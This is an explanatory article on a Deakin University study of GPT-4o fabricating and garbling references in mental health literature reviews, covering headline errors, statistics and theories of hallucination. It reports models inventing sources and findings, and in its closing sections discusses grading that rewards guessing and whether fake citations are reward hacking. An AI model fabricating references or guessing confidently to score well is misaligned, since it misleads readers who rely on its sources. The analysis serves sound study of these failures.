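# The study behind the headline "ChatGPT fabricates references more than half the time"

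## What the headline claims and the terms needed to judge it

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. When people ask it for a literature review, it includes a list of references, some of which may describe articles that do not exist. On 20 November 2025, the technology news site Tech.co reported on a test of how often this happens, under the headline "Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time".

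*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, 2025) reports a test from Deakin University in Australia. A team of six asked GPT-4o, a language model then used in ChatGPT, for six literature reviews on mental health and tried to trace all 176 references in them. GPT-4o had fabricated 35 of the references, or 19.9%. Another 64 belonged to real publications but had at least one detail wrong. The headline's "more than half" combines the two groups, which make up 99 of the 176 references, or 56%.

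The headline is wrong as worded. About a fifth of the references were fabricated, and a little over half were either fabricated or had errors. Tech.co's story correctly uses "fabricates or erroneously cites" in its first sentence and later gives both percentages, but the headline keeps only "fabricates". The summary box in an earlier version of the story also mistakenly gave the number of references with errors as 141. That is the number of real references, of which 64 had errors.

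The distinction matters because a reader can usually still find an article when the page range is wrong, but will find nothing when the reference is fabricated. The statement that the fabricated reference was supposed to support then has no source. One fabricated reference in five is a serious failure in a scholarly text, even without exaggeration.

The team ran the test in June 2025, and the journal *JMIR Mental Health* published the paper on 12 November 2025. People sometimes wrongly date the study to August 2026. It is easy to confuse with *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, dated 25 August 2026, in which Seifi and Seyfi (2026) found some fault in 55% of 300 references from three models and judged 28.3% of the 300 fabricated.

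### What a reference contains

A reference is the entry that a reader uses to find a source. For a journal article it normally gives the authors, the year, the title and the journal, often with a volume, an issue and page numbers, and it may end with an identifier, a code that should lead to one publication and no other. (Many of the studies say "citation" where the word here is "reference".)

The most common identifier in scholarly work is the DOI (digital object identifier), such as 10.1016/j.crm.2018.01.001. The part before the slash belongs to the organisation that registered the DOI, usually a publisher, which also chooses the part after the slash. Entering the whole DOI on the DOI system's lookup page opens the publisher's page for that article. Medical papers often also have a PMID, a number that PubMed, the US government's database of medical and biological literature, assigns to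 each record.

Identifiers make references quick to check, but a working identifier is weak evidence that a reference is real until the reader looks at what it opens. Of the 35 references that GPT-4o fabricated in the Deakin test, 33 came with a DOI. Linardon reports that 21 of those DOIs opened a real article on an unrelated subject and the other 12 opened nothing. Seifi and Seyfi sensibly counted an identifier as correct only if it led to a publication with the same title and authors as the reference.

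### One reference in four versions

The DOI quoted above belongs to a paper by Sam Illingworth and Kirsten Jack on poetry and environmental change. The table gives the correct reference for that paper, then shows errors a reference can contain. Everything marked as an illustration is deliberately false.

| Version | What the reader sees | What a check turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Illingworth, S., and Jack, K. (2018). Rhyme and reason: using poetry to talk to underserved audiences about environmental change. *Climate Risk Management*. DOI 10.1016/j.crm.2018.01.001 | The article exists and every detail matches |
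| Inaccurate (illustration) | The same entry with the year 2019 | The article exists, but it came out in 2018 |
| Fabricated (illustration) | Hartwell, L., and Osei, D. (2019). Verse and recall: poetry workshops and memory for climate facts. *Climate Risk Management*. DOI 10.1016/j.crm.2018.01.001 | No such article exists, and the DOI opens Illingworth and Jack's paper |
| Accurate, but with an unsupported claim (illustration) | "Poetry boosts memory by 27%", followed by the correct 2018 entry | The article exists and every detail matches, but it contains no finding about memory |

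A *fabricated reference* matches no existing publication. An *inaccurate reference* leads to a real publication but has at least one bibliographic detail wrong. An *unsupported claim* is a statement credited to a real publication that does not contain it, even if the reference itself is correct.

The wrong year and the claim about memory both come from a real episode. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude, a chatbot from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to summarise the 2018 paper. The summary included the 27% figure and dated the paper to 2019. The study was qualitative. Illingworth and Jack ran poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol and analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. They never looked at memory, so Claude's answer contained an unsupported claim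 as well as an inaccurate reference. Illingworth caught the invention only because the paper was Illingworth's own, and a reader unfamiliar with it would have had no reason to doubt such a specific number.

By the same definition, the Tech.co headline is an unsupported claim, because the study behind it is real but does not report the finding in the headline.

The line between fabricated and inaccurate is less clear in practice than in the table. Linardon's team accepted a reference as real if they could find a publication that closely matched its title and authors, even if the volume number or DOI was wrong. The match did not have to be exact. Of the 141 references the team accepted as real, 22 had an error in the title and 21 had one in the author list. Seifi and Seyfi scored references from 0 to 3, giving 1 for a typo in the title or volume number, 2 for a wrong title, author, journal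 or year, and 3 only for complete fabrication.

A reference may have the right authors and journal but a title that only loosely resembles anything those authors published. One checker might treat it as a garbled version of a real article, and another as an invention. Such cases are probably too rare to change the results much, since the two experts who independently scored the 300 references for Seifi and Seyfi agreed on 286. Still, a difference of a few percentage points between two studies' fabrication rates may come from how each team classified these cases.

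### Two rates, and a word that blurs them

Two percentages recur in this research, and the headline went wrong by swapping one for the other:

- The *fabrication rate* is the number of fabricated references divided by all the references that the model generated. For the Deakin test it is 35 ÷ 176, or 19.9%.
- The *any-fault rate* adds the inaccurate references to the fabricated ones and divides by the same total. For the Deakin test it is (35 + 64) ÷ 176, or 56%.

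The fabrication rate is the share of references whose sources do not exist. The any-fault rate matters more to someone who hopes to paste the list into a manuscript unchanged. Only 77 of the 176 references in the Deakin study could have been used that way. The any-fault rate can never be lower than the fabrication rate, and it is often far higher, because a single wrong digit counts as a fault. If two checkers disagree over whether a mangled reference is fabricated or merely inaccurate, their disagreement affects the fabrication rate but not the any-fault rate.

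Linardon also reports that 45.4% of references contained errors, but that figure is 64 of the 141 real references. It cannot be added to the 19.9% that were fabricated, which is a share of all 176 references.

Neither rate covers unsupported claims. The Deakin team compared bibliographic details and did not report whether the 77 accurate references supported the sentences that cited them. A literature review could therefore have an any-fault rate of zero and still misreport every paper it cites.

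The word "hallucination" adds confusion because researchers define it differently. It broadly means fluent but false output. Linardon uses it for any false or unverifiable material and treats fabricated references as one type. Seifi and Seyfi apply it to every reference with any inaccuracy, even a typo in a volume number, so their "hallucination rate" of 55% is the share of references with at least one error. A reader who took the word to mean invention would wrongly conclude, as Tech.co did, that the models made up more than half of their references.

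### GPT-4o is a model and ChatGPT is a product

The headline's second problem is that it names ChatGPT, while the Deakin team tested GPT-4o. GPT-4o is a *model*, a trained neural network that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT is a *product*, an app and website that combines one or more models with tools such as web search and instructions from OpenAI that the user never sees. OpenAI often changes the model without changing the product's name.

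The name ChatGPT does not identify which model a person is using on a given day. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began moving paying subscribers to GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026, while people on the Free plan and the cheaper Go plan were to get GPT-6 Luna from the next day. Two people could have made the same request that week and received references from different models. ChatGPT also offered more than one model when the Deakin team ran its test. Linardon calls GPT-4o the most recent version of GPT, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that GPT-4.1 had reached paying ChatGPT users on 14 May 2025, the month before the test.

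Whether the system looks anything up also matters. A model that is *answering from memory* produces references from what it learned in training, without checking them against a library catalogue. With *web search*, the system fetches pages before or while it answers, so the model can copy an author's name or a DOI from a page. The same product can work either way. Seifi and Seyfi used the paid web versions of three chatbots, including ChatGPT, but switched search off and told the models to rely on training data. Their results therefore apply to answering from memory, not to ChatGPT with search on.

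Linardon reports that the team in the Deakin test started a new session for each prompt and cleared the chat history, but does not report whether web search was on. ChatGPT did offer search at the time. OpenAI lists it among the tools of o3-pro, which it released in ChatGPT on 10 June 2025. This gap in the paper matters because a fabrication rate of 19.9% would mean something different if GPT-4o could have looked up the articles.

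### What has happened to GPT-4o

GPT-4o is no longer in ChatGPT. OpenAI had already replaced it with GPT-5 as the default for all logged-in users in August 2025, before the Deakin paper came out. OpenAI (2026) says it withdrew GPT-4o around then, but brought it back after some paying users said they wanted more time to adapt and liked the older model's warmth. When OpenAI announced the final withdrawal on 29 January 2026, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

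OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular job. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the withdrawal did not extend to the API, through which software developers send text directly to a model. A team that wanted to repeat the Deakin test on the same model would have to use the API, and would then be testing GPT-4o without the rest of ChatGPT.

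ChatGPT has since moved through several generations of models. Most use had already shifted to GPT-5.2 when OpenAI announced the withdrawal, and OpenAI added GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking in early March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol began to reach paying users on 9 July 2026, and OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 6 August that free users would get GPT-5.6 Luna. Anyone who dates the headline to August 2026 is therefore applying it to models that did not exist when the Deakin team ran its test. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna took over in October. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented two newer models for developers and for ChatGPT Work and Codex, which are meant for longer tasks and programming. On 24 November, Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) reported that a version of GPT-6.2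 Sol tuned for everyday conversation was available in the Chat tab, where most people would request a literature review.

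## The Deakin University experiment with GPT-4o

Linardon and five colleagues at Deakin's School of Psychology tested whether GPT-4o's references get worse as the subject becomes more obscure. The question had practical importance because nearly 70% of mental health researchers in an earlier international survey led by Linardon reported using ChatGPT for research tasks such as writing and coding. Previous tests had compared whole disciplines, such as the natural sciences and the humanities, which differ in many ways besides how well known they are. The Deakin team stayed within mental health and varied the disorder and how specific the request was.

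### Six requests for a literature review

The team chose three disorders. Major depressive disorder has a huge research literature, and most people have heard of it. Binge eating disorder, in which people repeatedly lose control and eat unusually large amounts, is less studied and less well known. Body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that other people barely notice, is the least studied and least known to the public of the three.

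GPT-4o wrote two reviews of each disorder. The general review was meant to cover causes, social and economic effects, and treatments. The specialised review was meant to cover digital interventions, such as therapy delivered through an app or website, and what makes them more or less effective. Linardon cites more than 100 clinical trials of digital interventions for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder.

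Each prompt told GPT-4o to act as an academic researcher and write about 2,000 words with at least 20 references to peer-reviewed sources, preferably from the last ten years. Prompts of the same type differed only in the name of the disorder. The team did not test the prompts on GPT-4o beforehand, to keep earlier runs from influencing the results.

The team deliberately kept the prompts plain so that they would resemble what a researcher would really type, and followed the style of a 2023 test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Walters and Wilder. They considered asking the model to reason step by step, showing it worked examples, or supplying it with retrieved documents, but decided against all three. The results are therefore relevant to ordinary use, but they don't show how much better a more careful user could do.

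GPT-4o's reviews ran from 1,096 to 1,326 words, between 55% and 66% of the requested length. The review of digital interventions for body dysmorphic disorder had 17 references, three short of the minimum, and the other five had between 24 and 36. The team collected one output per prompt, so every result in the paper is based on six reviews.

### How the team decided that a reference was fabricated

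It is harder to show that an article does not exist than to find one that does, because a failed search may just be a poor search. Linardon describes a sequence of checks, which stopped as soon as one of them turned up a match:

1. Look for the reference in Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic work.
2. Search for the full list of authors, to find any publication of theirs that resembles it.
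3. Search for the full title.
4. Repeat the process in Google, Scopus (a large database of academic literature), PubMed and WorldCat (a shared catalogue of library holdings).
5. Go through the journal volume and issue in which the article should have appeared, and use the search function on the publisher's website.

The last step is the most convincing because it does not depend on a database having indexed the article. If an article is missing from the issue where it supposedly appeared, and no search finds it elsewhere, it is almost certainly invented. The step does not work for books, but 165 of the 176 references were to journal articles.

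The procedure relied on someone's judgement of whether a real publication "closely matched" a garbled reference, and Linardon does not report that a second person judged the matches independently. A few borderline cases could therefore have been classified differently.

Once the team had found the real publication, they compared up to eight details: authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue, pages and DOI. They ignored formatting errors, such as a journal name without italics. They also did not count a missing detail as an error. If GPT-4o left out a volume number, for example, the team excluded that reference when calculating how often volume numbers were wrong.

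### Results for the six reviews

The table shows the results for each review. Linardon gives the fabricated and accurate references, and the inaccurate ones are the remainder.

| Review | References | Fabricated | Inaccurate | Accurate | Fabrication rate | Any-fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, general | 35 | 1 | 8 | 26 | 3% | 26% |
| Depression, digital interventions | 33 | 3 | 15 | 15 | 9% | 55% |
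| Binge eating, general | 36 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 17% | 50% |
| Binge eating, digital interventions | 24 | 11 | 5 | 8 | 46% | 67% |
| Body dysmorphic, general | 31 | 10 | 18 | 3 | 32% | 90% |
| Body dysmorphic, digital interventions | 17 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 24% | 59% |
| All six | 176 | 35 | 64 | 77 | 20% | 56% |

GPT-4o fabricated fewer than half the references in each of the six reviews. The highest share was 11 of 24, in the review of digital interventions for binge eating disorder, so Tech.co's headline is wrong even about that review.

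The share of references with any fault ranges from 26% to 90% across the reviews. Someone who had asked only for the general review of depression would have found one fabricated reference in 35 and might have thought the problem of fabricated references was almost solved. In the general review of body dysmorphic disorder, which the same model wrote from the same prompt with only the disorder's name changed, three of the 31 references were usable without correction.

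### What was wrong with the inaccurate references

Trivial slips alone do not explain the high share of references with at least one error. This table shows how often each detail was wrong in the references to real publications.

| Detail | Wrong | References checked for it | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | 51 | 135 | 38% |
| Volume | 39 | 130 | 30% |
| Pages | 39 | 131 | 30% |
| Issue | 36 | 129 | 28% |
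| Year | 33 | 141 | 23% |
| Title | 22 | 141 | 16% |
| Journal | 20 | 132 | 15% |
| Authors | 21 | 141 | 15% |

The 64 inaccurate references contained 261 errors, or about four each. Some errors cause others, since a reference that names the wrong journal will usually have the wrong volume and pages too. Even so, the typical inaccurate reference had much more wrong with it than a mistyped digit. The general review of body dysmorphic disorder was again the worst, with a wrong title in nine of its 21 references to real publications and a wrong DOI in 14 of the 19 that had one.

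DOIs were the least reliable detail. Of the 168 that GPT-4o supplied, 84 were wrong, including 33 in fabricated references and 51 in references to real publications. Of the 33 in fabricated references, 21 opened unrelated articles, so a reader who checked only that each DOI led to an article would have accepted those references.

### Differences between the disorders

The fabrication rate was 6% for depression (4 of 68 references), 28% for binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48). To test whether chance could explain the gap, Linardon used a chi-square test, which compares the actual counts with the counts expected if every group had the same underlying rate. At the overall rate of 19.9%, there would have been about 13.5 fabricated references for depression, 11.9 for binge eating disorder and 9.5 for body dysmorphic disorder. The test gave P=.001, which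 means that if the disorders had equal rates and each reference were independent of the others, differences at least this large would occur about once in a thousand tests.

The fabrication rate for depression differed from the rates for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. Those two rates were almost the same (P=.92), although the team had chosen the disorders as examples of moderate and low familiarity. The share of references that were either fabricated or inaccurate was 40% for depression, 57% for binge eating disorder and 79% for body dysmorphic disorder, which is the order the team expected. Linardon suggests this is because the model saw less about the less familiar disorders in training.

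### Mixed results for general and specialised reviews

The team also expected the specialised reviews to have more fabricated references. Overall, 24% of the references in the specialised reviews were fabricated, against 17% in the general ones, but chance could easily account for that gap (P=.21). The difference was statistically significant only for binge eating disorder, where the rate rose from 17% in the general review to 46% in the specialised one (P=.01). In the depression reviews, the number of fabricated references rose from one to three. For body dysmorphic disorder, the rate fell from 32% to 24%.

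Among the references to real publications, the share without errors was almost identical for the two types of review, at 55% and 54%. But for depression, the general review had a higher share of accurate references than the specialised one (77% versus 50%, P=.03), while for body dysmorphic disorder, the specialised review had the higher share (54% versus 14%, P=.01).

GPT-4o's review of digital interventions for body dysmorphic disorder had a lower fabrication rate than its general review of the disorder, and about half the rate of its specialised review of binge eating disorder. This doesn't fit the idea that obscurity drives fabrication. Digital interventions for body dysmorphic disorder have been tested in fewer trials than either of the other specialised topics, so the review of them should have had the highest rate of the six. Linardon calls the better accuracy unexpected and offers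 no explanation. GPT-4o may have avoided some fabricated references by stopping at 17, but a single output isn't enough to establish that.

The differences by type of review deserve little weight. The paper contains at least 20 significance tests with a threshold of P<.05 and reports no correction for running so many. If there were no real differences, about one test in 20 would still meet that threshold by chance. The result by disorder is stronger, because its P value is much smaller and the team had predicted that depression would do best.

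### The paper's "nearly two-thirds"

Of the 176 references, 35 were fabricated and 64 were inaccurate, for a total of 99, or 56%. Yet in the conclusion of the abstract, Linardon's team refers to "nearly two-thirds of citations being fabricated or inaccurate". Two-thirds of 176 would be about 117 references, 18 more than the team found.

The paper does not explain where "nearly two-thirds" came from. There are two likely sources, though both are inferences from the numbers:

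- **Swapped counts.** The discussion section mistakenly gives 77 as the number of real references with errors. In the results, 77 is the number without errors, and 64 had errors. Adding 77 to the 35 fabricated references gives 112, which is 64% of 176.
- **Percentages of different totals.** Adding the abstract's 19.9% for fabricated references to its 45.4% for inaccurate ones gives 65.3%, although the two percentages have different denominators.

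Either mistake would produce a figure that an author could reasonably round to "nearly two-thirds". The authors may have made the mistake while revising the paper. *Citation Fabrication by Large Language Models in Mental Health Research* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, gave the same counts in its abstract but did not mention two-thirds. The authors submitted the paper on 9 July 2025, received the journal's comments on 22 August and returned a revised version two days later.

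The published paper has other errors. Its abstract lists 20 of the 34 real references on body dysmorphic disorder (59%) as accurate. The correct count is 10 (29%), which appears in the results section and matches the total from the two reviews (3 + 7). The paper also gives a chi-square value of 0.4 with P=.84 for the comparison of accuracy between general and specialised reviews. The counts give 0.04, which matches that P value, so a zero is probably missing.

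None of this affects the main findings. The counts for the six reviews add up correctly to 35, 64 and 77, and the other main chi-square results follow from them. But two numbers in the abstract are wrong, and anyone who quotes only the abstract will repeat them.

### How others reported the result

Tech.co and PsyPost, a website about psychology research, covered the paper on 20 November 2025. Tech.co's headline gave the right proportion but described it wrongly, while PsyPost's did the reverse. Tech.co's story put the combined share at 56.2%, a figure that does not appear in the paper.

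The headline of Petrova's (2025) PsyPost article, *Study finds nearly two-thirds of AI-generated citations are fabricated or contain errors*, correctly distinguishes fabricated citations from those with errors but overstates their combined share, repeating a mistake in the paper's abstract. The article reports that GPT-4o fabricated 35 of the 176 references and that "almost half" of the other 141 had errors. Almost half of 141 is at most 70, so at most 105 references, or 60% of the total, were fabricated or had errors. The headline also refers to "AI-generated citations" in general, although Petrova explains later in the article that the team tested one model and took one output per prompt.

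The error in PsyPost's headline is easier to forgive, since it came from the authors' own summary, and it is also less misleading. PsyPost's readers would overestimate the share of references with any fault by about ten percentage points, while Tech.co's would think the fabrication rate was more than two and a half times what the team found.

Later researchers have cited the study for its comparison of disorders. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of fabricated references across several models, correctly gives the fabrication rates as 28% to 29% for the less visible disorders and 6% for depression. It does not mention that each percentage comes from only two outputs.

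### How much six outputs can establish

GPT-4o's output varies by chance, so the same prompt could have produced a better or worse list on another try. Linardon acknowledges that the team did not measure this variation.

The usual way to express such uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well. If every reference were an independent draw, the standard Wilson formula for proportions would give intervals of about 15% to 26% for the fabrication rate and 49% to 63% for the any-fault rate. Even on that generous assumption, the any-fault rate could be slightly below half.

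The assumption is too generous because references in the same review share a topic and come from the same run of the model. If one is bad, the others are more likely to be bad, as the gap between the best and worst reviews suggests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in reading-comprehension tests that ask several questions about one passage, and warns that ordinary intervals are probably too narrow there.

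Survey statisticians deal with this through the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, gives the formula:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of references per review, which is 176 ÷ 6, or about 29. ρ (rho) measures how alike the references within a review are. It is 0 if two references from the same review are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if all the references in a review have the same outcome. Dividing the number of references by the design effect gives the number of independent references that would carry the same information.

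For the Deakin data, a standard estimate of ρ for fabrication is about 0.12, so the design effect is about 4.4. The 176 references then give about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval for the fabrication rate widens to about 10% to 35%. For any fault, ρ is about 0.17, the design effect is 5.8 and the interval is about 39% to 72%.

These wider intervals are rough because six groups are far too few to estimate ρ well. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups for corrections of this kind. *Position* (2025), a paper on error bars in small tests of language models, also finds that the standard correction for grouped questions can fail when there is little data. The team picked the three disorders because they differed, so the six reviews are not a random sample of mental health topics and cannot support an estimate for the whole field under any formula.

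The interval for fabrication stays well below half even after the correction. The share of references with any fault is less certain. It was more than half in these six reviews, but GPT-4o's usual rate on such topics could have been lower.

The evidence for a difference between disorders is also weaker when the unit of analysis is the review rather than the reference. The two depression reviews had the lowest fabrication rates of the six. There are 15 ways to choose two reviews out of six, so this would happen by chance about 7% of the time. That is some evidence that GPT-4o did better on depression, but much weaker evidence than P=.001 suggests. Running each prompt ten times would have tested the difference far better than checking more references from the same six outputs.

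### Whether GPT-4o could search the web

Linardon does not report whether search was on, so only indirect evidence is available. The team probably used the ChatGPT app or website, since they cleared the chat history, which a developer sending text through the API would not normally need to do. In that case, search may have been available without anyone selecting it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), ChatGPT could search the web automatically, depending on the request, or the user could click an icon to start a search. By February 2025, four months before the test, OpenAI had opened the feature to everyone in the regions it served.

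The team decided against prompts that would supply GPT-4o with retrieved documents, which suggests that it answered from memory. They evidently did not set out to test a system that looks things up, but GPT-4o may still have searched automatically.

The fabricated references do not settle the question either, because GPT-4o could invent sources even with search available. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined 387 web addresses from a version of GPT-4o with search. Of these, 8.8% did not work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so the pages had probably never existed. This figure is not directly comparable with the Deakin team's 19.9%, because the paper checked web addresses instead of full references.

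The Deakin result is easiest to interpret as a test of GPT-4o's memory. The high share of wrong DOIs fits that interpretation, since a model that had opened the publisher's page could have copied the DOI from it, but this is still an inference. If GPT-4o searched for some of the reviews and not others, that could explain part of the difference between them.

### What the authors say about the limits

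Besides the single output per prompt, Linardon notes that the findings may not hold for other disorders, disciplines or language models, and that better prompts might have reduced the errors. The paper suggests asking the model to verify its references and specifying a structured format for them, but the team did not test either approach.

Linardon nevertheless recommends careful prompt design, and suggests that researchers use language models mainly for well-established subjects and check the results more carefully in specialised areas. The study gives only limited support for that distinction. Depression is as well established as any topic in mental health, and more than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for it. Yet 18 of the 33 references in GPT-4o's review of those treatments were flawed, including three that were fabricated.

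## Why a language model writes references that do not exist

The Deakin team counted GPT-4o's fabricated references but did not study how GPT-4o produced them. A language model builds text out of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It takes all the text so far, assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and adds one of the more likely ones. It then repeats the process with the longer text, and when it answers from memory, it does nothing else.

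### How a reference takes shape

Training text contains millions of references, so a model reliably learns that a title follows the authors and a volume number follows the journal. The details of a particular paper may appear only a few times. When the model reaches the volume number, the format requires a number even if the model hasn't learned the right one.

*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) examines each part of a reference that GPT-4.1 wrote when asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy.

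| Part | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Closest real material |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan and two others | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, co-authors of a 2007 paper on product preferences |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | A 2005 paper by other authors, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis" |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal |
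| Year, volume, issue, pages | 2010, 12(1), 1–10 | None |

The model probably produced this nonexistent reference piece by piece, with each piece fitting the text before it. The topic makes surnames from marketing papers more likely. Once "Chitturi" is in place, "Raghunathan" becomes much more likely, because the two names occur together in real references. The initials are wrong, since both researchers' first names begin with R. The title opens with the same four words as a real one but continues with "customer data", a far more common phrase than "iso-value curves". A journal about marketing data suits that title, and almost any small numbers look right after the journal's name.

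This is a reconstruction. Niimi identified the sources by resemblance and did not trace them in GPT-4.1's training data.

Very small models can produce the format of a reference with little knowledge of the literature. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for references on 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), wrote 215 references, and the checking software could verify only 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were to one book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. The larger Qwen3 8B used 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

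### Why errors come in clusters

A model can usually get each detail of a reference right and still get many references wrong. Suppose a reference has eight details and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are right is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so about one reference in three would have an error. To get 95% of references entirely right, the model would have to get each detail right 99.4% of the time.

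Errors in a reference tend to occur together. In the Deakin test, they were concentrated in a minority of GPT-4o's references to real publications. If the errors were independent, multiplying GPT-4o's accuracy rates for the eight details would give the share of these references expected to be free of errors. That share is about 10%, or a little higher because some references lacked a detail or two. The actual share was 55%.

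One reason is that the model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so after writing a wrong journal, it writes a volume and page numbers to match. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often errors occurred together in references from three models with web search on. When the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time. When the year was wrong, the journal or conference was also wrong 87% of the time. Title errors were more isolated because many titles differed from the real ones in minor ways. Only 33% of references with a wrong title also had the wrong authors.

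The other reason is that a model learns some papers much better than others, and it tends to get every detail of a well-learned paper right. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write 108,000 computer science references from memory. When asked for five references at a time, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B, got the authors right in 16% of them and each of the other four details right in 40% to 55%. If those errors were independent, fewer than 1% of the references would be entirely correct, but 10.5% were. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then fell sharply, which suggests that the models started with the papers they had learned best.

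### Writing and recognising valid statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a general mathematical account of such errors. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. The first part of the argument concerns *pretraining*, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. This produces a *base model*, which later training turns into an assistant.

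The authors imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text and half are random plausible errors. A base model can take this quiz without writing anything. An item counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and as an "error" otherwise. Mistakes on the quiz then imply mistakes in writing:

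- **Errors that pass as valid.** Each has a probability above 1/|E|. If 10% of all the errors pass, the model must write those errors at least 10% of the time.
- **Valid statements that fail.** Suppose these make up 10% of the training text. A model that imitates the text well will also devote about 10% of its output to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can fill only a sliver of that 10%, because each has such a low probability, so errors fill the rest.

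In this example the model gets 10% of the quiz wrong and writes errors at least 20% of the time, minus small corrections. The general result is:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. For references |V|/|E| should be tiny, since the plausible references that nobody wrote vastly outnumber the real ones. δ (delta) measures miscalibration, here the gap between the model and the training text in how much probability each places above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small, because a model with a large gap could imitate the text better through a simple adjustment.

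### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training data. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

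The reasoning comes from an estimate by Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. A model asked about facts it has not seen can only guess or abstain. The exact bound subtracts corrections, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, or about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for 100 million.

References fit this theory only partly. A model cannot infer from a paper's subject that the paper starts on page 145, but it can learn that volume numbers usually rise with the year. The theory paper does not calculate the bound for references, so it cannot predict the 19.9% that the Deakin team found. It does explain why a model could fabricate references even if every reference in its training text were correct.

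### Grading that rewards guessing

*Post-training*, which turns a base model into an assistant, could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten widely used tests they reviewed, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit.

The table shows the average score for a guess when a right answer earns one point. "I don't know" always scores 0.

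| Chance of being right | Wrong answer costs nothing | Wrong answer costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Under ordinary grading, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Developers who select models by ordinary test scores will therefore favour the ones that guess. With the 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points.

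The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the test instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, although the paper mistakenly gives it as 2. The authors want to change the scoring of established tests because adding a separate test for false statements would have little influence while many others still reward guessing.

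### Objections and an attempt to test the theory

Kalai and colleagues argue that only base models will always produce plausible falsehoods, although some writers have concluded that all language models will. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would produce none. It would not contradict the inequality, because it would imitate ordinary text poorly. They accept that web search reduces errors, but ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

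*Innovation* (2026) draws attention to how the theory treats truth. In an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything that belongs to the distribution that the training documents come from. A fabricated reference in those documents would therefore count as a fact, and a real article that they could never mention would count as false. The 2025 paper avoids this by separating valid statements from errors from the start, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors. It argues that flawed text would probably push error rates higher still.

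The theory is also crude about long answers, as the authors acknowledge. It counts any response that contains a falsehood as an error, so all six Deakin reviews are errors, and the one with a single fabricated reference counts the same as the one with 11.

More importantly, the paper does not test whether models fabricate because training rewards guessing or because they lack the facts. Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, using 900 questions and 12 versions of openly available models. Each of three model families supplied a base model and versions from three later stages of training. The questions were about well-known works, obscure works, and works that did not exist.

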